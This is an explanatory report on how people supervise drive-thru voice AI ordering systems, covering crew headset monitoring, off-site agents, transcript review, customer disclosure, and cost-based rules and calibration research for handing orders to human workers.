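# Human oversight of automated restaurant ordering during trials and rollout

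## What is an automated ordering system, and how widely is it used?

An automated ordering system at a drive-thru, usually called voice AI, is software that talks with customers and enters their orders in the restaurant's sales system. It takes over the job of the worker with a headset who greets each driver, keys in the order and gives the total. Other employees still cook, pack and hand over the food, and one of them can speak to the customer when the software can't handle an order.

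The US has roughly 200,000 drive-thrus, which bring in about 70 to 75% of fast-food restaurants' revenue, according to Lazarus (2026) in *The next wave of AI drive-thrus is here*. Chains have been trying to automate drive-thru ordering for about five years. McDonald's began testing an IBM system in 2021 at more than 100 restaurants and ended the test in July 2024, after people had mocked its mistakes on social media, according to Techlicious' *McDonald’s quietly tests AI drive-thru ordering at 5 Chicago locations* (2026). Suppliers have since switched to large language models, as an executive at the supplier SoundHound describes in SmartBrief's *Voice AI finds its voice in the restaurant industry*. The first systems' mistakes are therefore weak evidence of how well today's systems work.

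### One order, from the lane to the kitchen

Suppose a driver wants a chicken sandwich combo with coleslaw instead of fries, and a lemonade to drink. The restaurant ran out of lemonade ten minutes ago.

When a car drives over a sensor, the voice AI starts. If the sensor misses the car, the driver waits without being greeted. A microphone and a speaker at the menu board connect to equipment indoors. Audivi (2026), a software supplier, offers a kit with the headset maker Quail Digital that includes a base station, a headset for the crew, and a box that runs the ordering software.

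Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. Omilia, the company behind Taco Bell's system, uses noise filtering and small language models tuned to the acoustics of the lane, and advertises a delay of less than a second. In the example, a passing truck might drown out the word "coleslaw", or a child in the back seat might add "nuggets" to the transcript. The transcript doesn't show that a word is wrong. One remedy is for the software to estimate how likely it is to be correct and request a person's help when the estimate falls below a set level, called the confidence threshold.

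The next step is interpretation, which means matching the customer's words to things the restaurant can sell. When Wendy's announced its system in 2023, Fortune's headline noted that the software would treat "milkshake" as "Frosty", the chain's name for the drink. The combo is harder because the software has to work out that the coleslaw replaces the fries, and whether the swap changes the price. If it mistakes the swap for an addition, our driver gets both sides and is charged for both. Sales systems record a swap as a modifier, a coded change to a standard item, and the right modifier has to exist. *Conversational AI Drive-Thru* (Keefner, 2026) reports that Bojangles, a chicken chain based in North Carolina, added about 550 menu entries in the first month of its system to cover the many ways customers asked for the foods it already sold.

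Voice AI can sell a lemonade that is out of stock if its stock data is out of date. Omilia describes its software as adapting to each restaurant's stock in real time, but it can adapt only as fast as the stock record changes. Roux, a Burger King executive, said in *Burger King pilots AI chatbot Patty to monitor drive-thru friendliness* that once an item is marked unavailable, the chain's menus update everywhere within 15 minutes. During that delay, voice AI could sell a lemonade that ran out ten minutes earlier, even if it transcribed the order correctly.

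The system replies through the speaker. It might apologize about the lemonade, offer iced tea, and perhaps suggest adding a dessert. If the reply is slow, the driver may start again and talk over it. Vague replies can make errors hard to notice. For example, "One chicken combo with coleslaw" doesn't make clear whether the coleslaw has replaced the fries or been added to them.

In the current McDonald's test, the software shows the finished order and its total on a screen, then prompts the driver to pull ahead. This is the driver's best chance to catch a mistake before the kitchen starts cooking, provided the driver reads the screen and it lists any changes as well as the main items.

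Last, the software enters the order in the sales system, which passes it to the kitchen. In AIM Consulting's *The Future of the Drive-Thru is Here* (2026), the supplier of one such product says the product needs connections to the lane's audio, the menu data and the sales system. Keefner stresses that an order can sound right in the conversation and still reach the kitchen wrong. If the coleslaw does not match a valid modifier, the kitchen may see a standard combo, and a driver who heard and saw the right order gets fries. The crew can also pack fries by mistake when the ticket is correct.

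This chain of steps gives two measures that are easy to confuse. Order accuracy is the share of orders that the customer receives complete and correct, including special requests, so it counts the crew's packing errors as well as the software's errors. The intervention rate is the share of orders that a person enters, corrects or takes over during the conversation. An intervention is called a handoff when the conversation passes from the voice AI to a person. A system can have a low intervention rate and poor order accuracy if nobody notices the errors in time. Companies often publish figures that don't clearly correspond to either measure. Bojangles, for example, reports a "success rate" of 98%, which, as Keefner points out, could refer to recognized speech, completed orders or orders that no employee touched. Arc, a start-up that Lazarus profiles, checks both whether the software finished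 the order without human help and whether the food matched the request.

### Why the drive-thru is a hard setting

Customers at a touchscreen kiosk can choose only from the available options, but at a drive-thru speaker they can say anything, in any accent and any order, while outdoors next to an engine. Olivia Moore, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Lazarus that the drive-thru is "by far the hardest kind of environmental setup" for voice AI, with children screaming and people changing their minds halfway. Omilia, which sells a product for drive-thrus, describes them in similar terms. Both Omilia and Moore's firm, which has invested in Arc, gain if the problem looks difficult, but their description will probably match the experience of anyone who has ordered for a full car.

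Software has difficulty handling changes to an order. When a customer who has ordered several items says "Actually, make that a large," the words alone may not show which item they mean. Having several speakers makes this harder, since a passenger's remark might be an order, a correction or a joke. Customers also speak different languages, though systems have clearly improved at handling this. In 2023 the system at Checkers and Rally's, one burger company with two restaurant names, detected whether a customer was speaking English or Spanish and answered in that language, according to *Checkers and Rally’s Drive-Thru Voice Assistant Now Take Orders in Spanish*. It can now follow a driver who switches languages in the middle of an order, the payments news site PYMNTS reports.

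Menus differ by restaurant and by day because regions have their own items, franchised restaurants may have their own configurations, and promotions come and go. A chain with 900 automated lanes therefore probably has hundreds of different menus. To handle this, Omilia's software reads each restaurant's current menu and needs no manual retraining when the menu changes.

Delays matter more in a single drive-through lane than on the phone, because every extra question also holds up the cars behind. Chains want the software to adjust to the queue. Joe Park, an executive at Taco Bell's parent company Yum Brands, said in Axios' *Nvidia and Yum Brands team up to expand AI ordering* (2025) that a restaurant with four or five cars in line could suggest items that are quicker to make. Omilia, the supplier, says that orders at Taco Bell now take about as long with voice AI as with a worker, and sometimes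 less. Omilia has an interest in this claim, but it concerns the current system, and nothing about drive-through ordering rules it out.

### The parties and who pays

The chain owns the brand and the menu and usually negotiates with the technology supplier, but most of the restaurants may belong to franchisees. A franchisee is an independent business that runs restaurants under the chain's brand and pays much of their cost, including the crew's wages. The franchisee can therefore save any working hours that voice AI frees or use them elsewhere, but it also pays for refunds and loses customers if the system works badly.

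Chains sometimes carry part of the cost or the early risk. According to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026), McDonald's is backing the rollout of ArchIQ, a restaurant operating system that includes its new voice AI, with $8.5 billion in support for franchisees through 2036. Dairy Queen tried its system in company-owned restaurants before inviting selected franchisees to join. Suppliers also compete on equipment costs. Audivi and Quail Digital give the software box free to restaurants that take both companies' products, and AIM Consulting promotes software that works with a restaurant's existing sales system. Suppliers that give away the box probably recover its cost through the price of the service.

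The supplier on a restaurant's contract may be reselling another company's software. Checkers and Rally's company-owned restaurants, for example, first got their voice AI through Presto, which was reselling a system made by Hi Auto. Restaurant Dive reports that Yum built its own system with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025, separate from the one Taco Bell gets from Omilia.

Off-site agents, the least visible people involved, work outside the restaurant and listen to, enter or correct orders taken through voice AI. A driver at the speaker may have no way of knowing that they are involved. If the supplier employs the agents and does not pass on the cost of their wages, those wages reduce its margin, so it has a reason to need fewer agents and to appear to need fewer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Presto Automation with misleading investors about how autonomous its system was.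 A claim that no employee helped with an order can be true of the restaurant's crew even if an off-site agent typed it in, so an intervention rate means little unless readers know whose interventions it includes.

### How many restaurants use it

Chains normally expand by staged rollout, moving from a few restaurants to many with a decision at each step. They are now at very different steps. The counts below come from the chains and their suppliers, mostly through the trade press, and nobody has audited them. Taco Bell's latest count is from Small (2026), *Taco Bell Put AI in 900 Drive-Thrus*, and Bojangles' is from QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026). Wendy's gave its number on an earnings call that Restaurant Dive covered in 2025, and McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025) names Google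 as Wendy's supplier. Burger King's number is from Verdict Foodservice's *Burger King pilots AI chatbot*. Hi Auto (2026) announced the Checkers and Rally's extension, which runs through 2030.

| Chain | Date of figure | Restaurants with voice AI | Supplier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taco Bell | November 2026 | more than 900 | Omilia | Small |
| Bojangles | October 2026 | nearly 500 | Hi Auto | QSR Web |
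| Checkers and Rally's | November 2026 | more than 360 planned by end of March 2027 | Hi Auto | PYMNTS |
| Wendy's | 2025 | more than 160 | Google | Restaurant Dive |
| Burger King | early 2026 | fewer than 100, as a test | not named | Verdict Foodservice |
| McDonald's | June 2026 | 5, as a test | Google | Techlicious |
| Dairy Queen | April 2026 | no number given | Presto | Dairy Queen |

Bojangles uses voice AI in nearly 500 of its more than 880 restaurants, a far larger share than the other chains. Taco Bell had 7,665 US restaurants in late 2025, according to QSR Magazine's *Yum! Brands to Acquire 128 Taco Bell Restaurants for $670 Million*, so about 12% of them use it. McDonald's has roughly 14,000 US restaurants and is testing it in five. That number is a little hard to reconcile with a claim by a franchisee in the trial of more than a million transactions. Bojangles handles about a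 million voice AI orders a week, or some 2,000 per restaurant, and at that rate five restaurants would need almost two years to reach a million.

The larger deployments have also grown less than the announcements suggest. Checkers and Rally's told QSR Web that it already had voice AI in more than 350 restaurants when it added Spanish in 2023, so "more than 360" in 2027 is hardly an expansion unless the number fell in between. Bojangles was already close to 500 in 2025. *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026) put Taco Bell's count at more than 890 in July 2026, and it was more than 900 in November.

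Restaurant chains' plans for automated ordering have grown. Taco Bell aims to have it in more than 1,500 restaurants by the end of 2026, Bojangles aims to add it to another 100 by the middle of 2027, and McDonald's will begin its US rollout in 2027. McDonald's has reportedly already started installing the Google computing equipment across its US restaurants (Financial Express, *McDonald’s tests new AI platform to handle drive-thru orders*). Wendy's planned to have automated ordering in more than 500 restaurants by the end of 2025, but it also planned to close 5 to 6% of its restaurants in the first half of 2026 (Bacon, 2026, *Wendy’s will continue closing hundreds of stores through mid-2026*).

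The chains in the table have roughly 2,000 automated lanes in total, about 1% of the drive-thrus in the US. This counts about 350 lanes for Checkers and Rally's and none for Dairy Queen. Including other chains would raise the total. SoundHound alone counts more than 16,000 restaurants using its software, including White Castle's, but in some of them the software only answers the phone.

Employees still step in on many automated drive-thru orders. QSR Magazine's 2026 Drive-Thru Report draws on mystery shoppers, who are paid to order as ordinary customers and record what happens. They observed voice AI orders at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, and the software completed 40% of them without an employee stepping in, double the previous year's rate, according to PYMNTS.

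## How do people supervise the system during a store trial?

A person can fix an order in time only by following it as it happens. In some trials, the crew listen through their headsets and speak when needed. In others, agents in another building or country enter or check each order. Staff can also review recordings after the customer has driven away, which is too late to fix that order but can reveal errors that everyone missed at the time. A trial can combine all of these methods.

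### Crew listening on headsets

Drive-thru crews can supervise the system through the headsets they already wear, so this arrangement needs little new equipment. Google's voice AI relies on this kind of supervision. *Conversational AI Agents in Drive-Thrus*, by De Jong, Min and Lai, describes crew members who listen to orders as they come in and interrupt when the software makes an error, a request is complex or the customer prefers a person. They activate the headset to speak, just as they did before the trial.

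A worker can listen to the software take orders while doing another task, and step in when there is a problem. For example, a worker at the pay window might be making change for one car while listening in one ear as the software greets the next driver. If the driver asks for lemonade and it has run out, the worker switches on the headset, says there is none left and offers iced tea. At Wendy's, the worker who steps in then completes the order, according to the public radio station WYSU (2023).

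Listening works best for errors that a person can hear, such as a wrong item in the read-back or a passenger's joke that the software treats as an order. The crew also know things the software may not, such as what ran out ten minutes ago. They are less likely to catch an order that sounds right but reaches the kitchen wrong, because the headset carries only the conversation. They get another chance at the window, where a worker who heard "coleslaw" may notice while packing the bag that the ticket lists fries. The kitchen has already cooked the fries by then, but the worker can still correct the order before the driver leaves.

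Crew members don't delay an order by listening silently, but if they speak to the driver, the delay lasts as long as the exchange. That might be a few seconds for a missing drink and much longer if the driver has to start again. Wendy's early results suggest that a lane can still be fast with the crew listening. Fortune (2024) reports that in the company's first test, in Columbus, Ohio, service times were 22 seconds shorter than the regional average. That comparison is weak, since the test restaurants may already have been faster than others in the region before the software arrived.

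The crew supervises the system, usually while doing another job, and the chain pays no extra wages for it. In Desert de Oro's *Voice AI in the Drive-Thru*, a Taco Bell franchisee's account of its own pilot, one restaurant's general manager found the software most helpful when the cashiers were on break and a single person had to cover both the counter and the drive-thru. That person was also the only one who could catch the software's mistakes. Another of the franchisee's managers values the system on late shifts, when very few people are working. Restaurants therefore most want the software when they have the fewest people to supervise it. A crew that small may or may not be able to catch the errors, but the franchisee's staff had to try. Usage hovered around 50%, which the company explains by saying that employees sometimes stepped in to clarify orders.

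Wendy's treats crew intervention as part of the design. "We build the human into the process," Vasconi, a Wendy's executive, told WYSU. The company reported 99% accuracy when a crew member stepped in to complete the order, and said that in its pilot the software handled an average of 86% of orders without the crew. If the two figures have the same base, the crew completed about 13 of every 14 orders that the software couldn't finish, in addition to doing their main jobs.

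Wendy's called the 86% figure accuracy, but it is the share of orders in which no crew member intervened, so it would rise if a distracted crew failed to correct errors.

### What Google's researchers saw in the restaurants

De Jong and colleagues, three Google employees, presented the most detailed public account of crew supervision at a workshop in April 2025. Google Cloud was piloting its voice AI with two unnamed US restaurant chains, and researchers made three site visits in Ohio and Florida between November 2023 and December 2024. Wendy's is probably one of the chains, since it uses Google's system and by 2024 had it in 36 company-operated restaurants in those two states.

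On each visit the researchers put on headsets, listened to customers ordering and watched the crew at the window and in the kitchen, noting when someone had to intervene. At two of the restaurants they also ordered food themselves. They stopped 47 customers for short interviews, seeking out people who had struggled to complete an order. They also interviewed 18 employees: 11 who worked at the payment or pick-up window, five shift managers and two district managers. They then looked for recurring themes in their notes for each chain separately and combined the results.

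Most customers liked the system. They described ordering as simple, and some preferred it to a rushed employee doing several things at once. Customers stayed satisfied even when a crew member had to step in, for instance to say an item was out of stock or to fix a misunderstanding.

In a minority of cases, the handoff went badly and customers had to repeat some or all of their order, which left them with a negative view of the software. This suggests a practical advantage to having the crew listen from the start, since a worker who joins halfway may have to ask for the whole order again. De Jong and colleagues concede that the early design work concentrated on the quality of the model, and they recommend giving the handoff the same care.

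Customers also adapted to the system. Regulars learned to name one item at a time and pause before the next. New customers had to work this out by trial and error, partly because restaurants either had no printed instructions or posted them away from the ordering screen. When a trial runs for months in the same few restaurants, more and more customers will therefore know how to order, and the crew will have less to fix than in a restaurant that has just switched the system on.

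Customers worried that the software would replace workers, while employees saw it as relief from understaffing, especially overnight, and from having to run the sales system, assemble orders and clean at the same time. The employees' view deserves weight because they supervised the software, but seven of the 18 were managers, and all 18 spoke to researchers from the company that supplied the system to their employer.

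The study can't show how well crew supervision works. It has no count of interventions, missed errors or customers who had to repeat themselves, and no comparison with lanes where a person takes the orders. Customers judged the conversation, and the researchers do not report checking whether the food in the bag was right. They made only three visits across two chains, so one chain was visited only once. Crews may also listen more carefully when visitors with headsets are standing in the kitchen. However, the researchers sought out customers who had had trouble and still heard mostly praise. This makes the finding about well-handled interventions more believable than it would be in an ordinary supplier's survey, but the finding only covers what annoys customers, which was the subject of the study.

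### Off-site agents

Crew members supervise the software as it takes a customer's order, but an off-site agent may do much more than supervise. The clearest description comes from *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the SEC order that settled the agency's case against the supplier Presto. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In the first version of Presto's own system, which restaurants began using in September 2022, an order went through these steps:

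1. The customer spoke at the menu board, and speech recognition turned the words into text.
2. The text appeared on the screen of an agent in another location, such as the Philippines or India.
3. The agent read it and entered the order into the ordering system.
4. The software turned the confirmation of the order into speech and played it to the customer.

An agent interpreted every order, because the software could not process one alone. The software only transcribed and talked. "Supervision" is not quite the right word for the agent's role, since the software made no decisions for the agent to supervise.

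That changed somewhat with the version Presto began piloting in June 2023, which could complete a minority of orders itself. People still watched those orders. Presto said in its *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing for investors, that human supervision ensured the software entered the order accurately, with someone ready to correct it immediately. An agent could thus switch between typing orders and checking them.

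Agents can catch errors of interpretation more easily than errors of transcription. An agent who reads "coleslaw instead of fries" will understand that it is a swap and can look for the right modifier before the order reaches the kitchen. But in the workflow the SEC describes, agents entered orders from on-screen text, so if a passing truck had drowned out the word "coleslaw", the agent would have seen an ordinary combo. The driver then has a chance to object when the order is confirmed aloud. An agent thousands of miles away also can't see that the drinks machine is out of lemonade, and will sell it unless somebody has updated the stock record.

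Agents may also have little time to correct a mistake. A slide in Presto's filing shows the order reaching the kitchen's display while the system is still finalizing it, so that staff can start early. This speeds up the lane, but if an agent spots a mistake at the end of the order, the kitchen may already be cooking the wrong item.

Every order that an agent enters is delayed while the agent reads and types. The SEC order gives no figure for this delay, but it shows that Presto's managers cared about it. In January 2022, one executive wrote to another that accuracy was "not a major concern" with humans in the loop, and added the next day that Presto would move to its own system only once that system's accuracy and delay were comparable.

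A laboratory experiment gives a rough idea of the difficulty. In *Too Slow to Be Useful?*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2022) connected an Amazon smart speaker to a person hidden in another room, who saw only a transcript of the user's words and sent back a reply for the speaker to read out. Eight pairs of participants exchanged 350 turns in 2019. Replies took 17.68 seconds on average, compared with roughly one to three seconds for commercial voice assistants. Users rated the replies 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy and 2.56 for speed.

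The 17-second delay can't be carried over to a drive-thru, because a trained agent with a fixed menu should be far quicker than a student making small talk. Ready-made replies that the hidden workers sent with a click took about 10 seconds, so much of the delay came from composing and typing. That pattern probably does carry over, and a good set of menu buttons would remove a lot of the delay. Even a small wait adds up over a conversation, since three extra seconds on each of five turns would hold up the lane by 15 seconds. People are still worth having despite the wait because they can make sense of incomplete transcripts. When a transcript in the experiment contained only part of a math question, the worker guessed what the user meant and answered it.

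Off-site agents take over some of the crew's work, but the supplier has to hire, train and pay them, and its wage bill grows with the number of orders. In late 2023, when agents abroad were involved in every order at most locations, restaurant staff still had to take over about 15% of orders on average, by Presto's count.

In May 2024 Presto announced a version without the agents. Presto (2024) expected fewer steps and therefore fewer delays, with the order going straight to the crew when the software could not finish it. A live test was still under way, so these benefits were unconfirmed, and the company had an obvious financial reason to drop the agents. Presto also pointed out that agents could intervene before the software had a chance to complete the order, and it expected the software to improve faster with more complete sessions to learn from. This matters for any trial, because an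 agent or a crew member on a headset who steps in early protects the customer but prevents anyone from seeing what the software would have done next. It might have recovered by asking "Did you want coleslaw instead of fries?", or it might have sent the kitchen a nonsensical order.

Other suppliers have also used people to support their software. Hi Auto's *Your Employee of the Month* (2024), a one-page sales sheet, lists "human oversight" as part of the product, alongside speech recognition and language understanding. When Presto was reselling Hi Auto's system in 2021 and 2022, its executives understood that human agents supported the system to some extent, but the SEC found that the company didn't understand in detail how much human involvement the system's performance required. Restaurants buying from Presto were unlikely to know either. A chain that wants to know who is supervising its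 trial has to ask the company that runs the software, and should also ask what share of orders those people are involved in.

### Review after the order

Reviewing orders afterwards is the least visible and least documented arrangement. Nobody supervises the order as it is placed. The system saves the recording or transcript and the order it entered. Later, a reviewer compares the two, works out what went wrong, and passes the problem to whoever can change the menu data or the software.

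Chains describe this work only in general terms. In MIT Learn's podcast episode *Hungry for Learning* (2025), Wendy's product manager Will Croushorn discusses how his team draws insight from speech data. Wendy's technology and operations staff also spent thousands of hours in its restaurants' dining rooms, watching and talking to crew and customers, and used what they learned to update the system. Such work produces repairs like the menu entries that Bojangles added in its first month.

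Reviewing transcripts catches no errors before the food is made, but it adds no delay and no work for the crew. Reviewers must be paid, and customers receive wrong meals until somebody finds the fault. Reviewers can find repeated errors more easily than a worker with a headset can. If the software always enters coleslaw as an extra side, each crew member may see the mistake once or twice a week and dismiss it, while a reviewer with a few hundred transcripts can see that it happens every time.

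The rarer an error is, the more orders a reviewer needs to check to find it. If an error affects a share *p* of orders and the reviewer checks *n* orders at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an error that affects one order in 200, a sample of 100 orders has a 39% chance of including it. Reaching 95% takes about 600 orders, or 20 hours of review at two minutes per order. At a restaurant with 2,000 automated orders a week, about what Bojangles handles, that error would occur ten times a week.

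For this to work, the sample has to be drawn at random from all orders, because the errors that reach the customer are in orders where no employee intervened. The orders in which an employee did intervene make a shorter list and are certain to contain a problem, but somebody has already caught those errors.

### Should customers know that a person is listening?

In Google's pilots, customers could read on the screen that a crew member was available at any time, but not that one was already listening to everything they said. Most of the customers interviewed had realized from the voice and the on-screen transcript that they were talking to software, and they valued being able to ask for a person. De Jong and colleagues think chains should consider disclosing the monitoring as well.

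They expect a notice to reassure customers that help is available if something goes wrong. It would also make ordering from a person a more real option, which matters most to people who are uncomfortable with the technology. They also suspect that customers ordered differently because they didn't know help was available. Some may have left out special requests because they didn't trust the software to handle them, and others may have ordered things the restaurant doesn't sell, to see what would happen. If they are right, the secrecy distorts the trial, because a customer who wants coleslaw but settles for fries is recorded as an easy order taken correctly.

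All of this is conjecture so far. De Jong and colleagues say further research is needed on how disclosure affects customers' behavior, comfort and satisfaction, and on whether it would raise the rate of successful orders. Disclosure could also backfire, because customers who know that a worker is on the line may ask for that worker immediately. That would add to the crew's load and make the software look worse than it is.

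One drawback of silent monitoring is that customers may not realize a worker is listening. According to McGraw Hill, Taco Bell employees were monitoring nearly every order in 2025, and customers who raised their voices at the software were sometimes surprised when a worker broke in and explained that they had been listening all along. One customer wondered why the chain used AI at all.

Drive-thru workers have always been able to hear the car, so a listening crew member is hardly a new intrusion. But customers may now believe nobody is there, and talk as if that were true. They are even less likely to expect off-site agents or stored recordings, and a sign that mentions only the crew would mislead them if an agent in another country were reading their words. A chain could cheaply test how a notice affects orders, because the screens are already in place. It could show the notice on alternate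 weeks and compare how often customers ask for a person, how many special requests they make and how many orders come out right. Customers also have a fair interest in knowing who can hear them, which is a reason to tell them whatever the test shows.

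## When should an order pass to a human worker?

A handoff starts when the software requests help, the customer asks for a person, or a crew member who is listening interrupts. The software can request help only when it detects a sign of trouble, such as a low confidence estimate or a third failed attempt at the same item. If it mistakenly adds a side of coleslaw with high confidence, the error won't trigger a request.

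Customers ask for a person when they notice a problem, or because they never wanted to talk to software. They need to know someone is available, and Burger King, for one, plans to offer a human option. A careful driver sometimes spots an error on the screen that the software missed. If the driver misses it too, only a crew member who is listening can catch it before the order is finished. A chain that relies on the software to flag orders for handoff therefore has no protection against the errors it makes with high confidence.

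In Google's ordering software, an escalation from the restaurant's equipment can include a reason, such as a declined payment, according to Google Cloud's developer documentation, *Method*. The entry for a crew member who breaks in has a field for how they did it, by headset or through the sales system, but none for why. A chain that wants to know what crew members keep fixing has to listen to recordings or ask the crew.

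### Does it matter who starts it?

The best evidence comes from text chats on a shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Alibaba ran on its Taobao site in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise software that handled some standard chats, while the workers continued to handle others themselves. The researchers matched each supervised chat with a similar one that a person had handled from the start.

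| What happened in the chat | Share of supervised chats | Customers who came back about the same problem | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request it couldn't handle | 44.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | up 6 points | down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | down 3 points (weak evidence) | down 0.52 |
| No handoff | 35.0% | no clear change | down 0.86 |

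Handoffs prompted by frustration went worst. They came late in the chat, and the workers who took over wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other handoffs. Wang and colleagues conclude that timing matters more than who starts the handoff.

The table probably overstates the harm of a late handoff. Alibaba randomized the workers, not the type of handoff, and the matching used only what was known when each chat began. Chats in which the customer became frustrated were going badly by definition, while many of their matches may have gone smoothly. Still, an annoyed voice is a poor trigger for a drive-thru handoff, because by then the driver has already had a bad time.

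### The usual triggers

Hi Auto, the supplier to Bojangles, lists low confidence, repeated failure, a request for a person and signs of frustration as triggers for passing an order to a worker. Restaurants have good reasons to add a few more. The responses below are suggestions, not any one company's policy.

| Trigger | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | A truck passes and two transcripts seem equally likely | Check the doubtful item with the driver, then hand off if it is still unclear |
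| Repeated misunderstanding | The driver has said "coleslaw" twice and the screen still shows fries | Hand off |
| Unavailable item | The lemonade has run out | Offer iced tea, and hand off only if the driver objects |
| Complex change | "Make the second one like the first, but no sauce" | Read it back, and hand off if the sales system has no matching modifier |
| Allergy question | "Is there egg in the coleslaw?" | Always hand off |
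| Implausible quantity | Eighty drinks for one car | Hold the order until a worker confirms it |
| Request for a person | "Can I talk to someone?" | Hand off at once |

Confidence estimates don't catch every order that should pass to a human worker. When a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water from Taco Bell's system, the software could have recognized every word correctly. Only a limit on quantities would stop such an order, and that is easy to program.

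Hi Auto also counts an unusual pronunciation or accent as a reason for low confidence. Drivers with some accents will therefore reach a worker more often than others. This is better than getting the wrong food, but a chain should check whether they also wait longer.

### A rule for handing off

For ordinary orders, the decision comes down to comparing two costs. Let *e* be the chance that the software gets this order wrong, *h* the chance that a worker would get it wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong order, and *c* the cost of interrupting the worker. If the software finishes the order, the expected cost is *e* × *L*. If a worker takes over, it is *h* × *L* + *c*. The handoff is cheaper when

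(*e* − *h*) × *L* > *c*

or, put another way, when *e* is greater than *h* + *c*/*L*.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A wrong order costs $8 in refunds, remade food and lost goodwill. A worker gets 5% of orders wrong, and interrupting the worker costs $0.60, which is two minutes of work at $18 an hour. Dividing $0.60 by $8 gives 7.5%, and adding the worker's 5% gives 12.5%. The software should hand off any order that it has more than a 12.5% chance of getting wrong, so its confidence threshold is 87.5%.

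Suppose our driver asks for coleslaw instead of fries while a truck goes past, and the chance of an error is 15%. Leaving the order to the software costs $1.20 on average, and handing it off costs $1.00, so a worker should take it. On a short-staffed shift, the interruption alone costs $1.20, which brings the cost of a handoff to $1.60 and raises the threshold to 20%, so the order stays with the software. This may be the right choice for the restaurant, but it makes the driver more likely to get the wrong food when the restaurant is short-staffed. A company can also change the threshold directly, as Presto did when it loosened its own.

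DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove a version of this rule in *Act or Escalate?*. They assume that the system's confidence is accurate and that the worker's time is the only expense of a handoff, so *h* is zero. A single confidence threshold of 1 − *c*/*L* then minimizes the expected cost. With the numbers above, that threshold would be 92.5%, but it falls to 87.5% here because the worker also makes mistakes.

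The software can also ask the driver a question before handing the order to a worker. Suppose an order has a 20% chance of being wrong, and asking "Coleslaw instead of fries?" costs $0.10 in lane time and cuts that chance to 8%. The expected cost of asking is $0.74, less than the $1.00 for a handoff or the $1.60 for continuing without asking. A second question usually helps less than the first, because whatever made the answer unclear is probably still there.

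### When the confidence estimate is wrong

The rule depends on the true chance of an error, which the software can only estimate. A well-calibrated system is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions into bands by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions.

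Good calibration isn't enough to decide which orders to hand off. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a system that always reports its average success rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell an easy case from a hard one. If voice AI gave every order a confidence of 90%, and 90% of its orders were right, the estimated chance of error would always be 10%, below the 12.5% threshold. It would therefore never hand off an order, including the one in ten that it got wrong.

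Bad calibration costs money only when it changes whether the software hands an order to a worker. If orders with a stated confidence of 95% are right 90% of the time, the software should still keep them. But if orders with a stated confidence of 90% are right only 80% of the time, the software keeps orders it should hand off, at an average loss of $0.60 each.

Language models tend to overestimate their own accuracy. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict outcomes such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Most of the models were small or are no longer current, but the result may still be relevant to drive-thrus, where suppliers such as Omilia use small models.

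The researchers also trained one small model to apply the cost rule. It made the right choice almost every time when they told it how accurate its prediction was likely to be, and about 84% of the time when they didn't. Estimating *e* is harder than teaching a model the arithmetic.

Training can improve the estimate as well. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to predict whether it would complete simulated household tasks, and its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mostly learned which tasks it tended to fail, and was much less able to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Ordering software with the same weakness might learn that side swaps are risky but be unable to identify which ones it had entered wrongly, so it would have to hand off all of them or none. The training also requires knowing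 which attempts failed, and restaurants never hear about many of their wrong orders.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of getting a confidence figure from a model. All three overstated the actual success rate, but the figures were still useful for ranking cases from more to less certain. A chain could therefore check a random sample of orders at each level of confidence and use the error rate it finds in place of the software's figure. If 20% of the sampled orders with a stated confidence of 90% are wrong, the chain would set *e* to 20% for all orders at that level.

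### When workers are scarce

In the rule, an interruption has a fixed price. In a restaurant, the price depends on how busy the crew are at that moment.

Horvitz and Paek (*Complementary computing*, 2007) studied when to transfer callers to an operator in Microsoft's internal phone directory, where a speech system tried to match callers to more than 20,000 names. The system succeeded on only 45% of about 60,000 logged calls. The old policy transferred callers after a fixed number of steps or mistakes. Their policy predicted at each step how much longer the call would take, and transferred the caller if waiting for an operator would be quicker. In simulations based on the logged calls, their policy made fewer early transfers as the wait for an operator grew.

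Speech recognition is far better now, but the reasoning still applies. The same project also found that the system became less accurate when nobody updated it as employees joined and left. Menus change faster than staff directories, so the error rates a restaurant measured in March may be wrong by June.

A restaurant also does not know at first how often its software will fail on each kind of order, or how long a worker will need to fix a failed order. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) proves that a system can learn both while serving customers. In the paper's mathematical model, tasks of several types arrive one at a time. A controller gives each task to a chatbot or leaves it for a single human agent, and any task that the chatbot fails joins the agent's queue.

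Their policy multiplies three numbers for each new task: how many tasks of that type are already waiting, the chatbot's estimated success rate on that type, and the penalty for leaving such a task unfinished. The chatbot gets the task if the product reaches a set threshold. For types with little data, the policy uses optimistic estimates of the success rate, in order to try the chatbot on them and measure its actual rate.

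The proof bounds regret, the extra loss compared with the best policy that knew all the rates from the start. For *T* tasks of *K* types, regret grows no faster than *K*√(*T* log *T*), up to a constant factor. Total regret keeps rising, but the average per task shrinks toward zero. When the number of tasks quadruples, the limit on regret per task falls by nearly half. The expected backlog in the human queue, divided by the number of tasks served, also goes to zero. The proof assumes that the agent and the chatbot together have some spare capacity.

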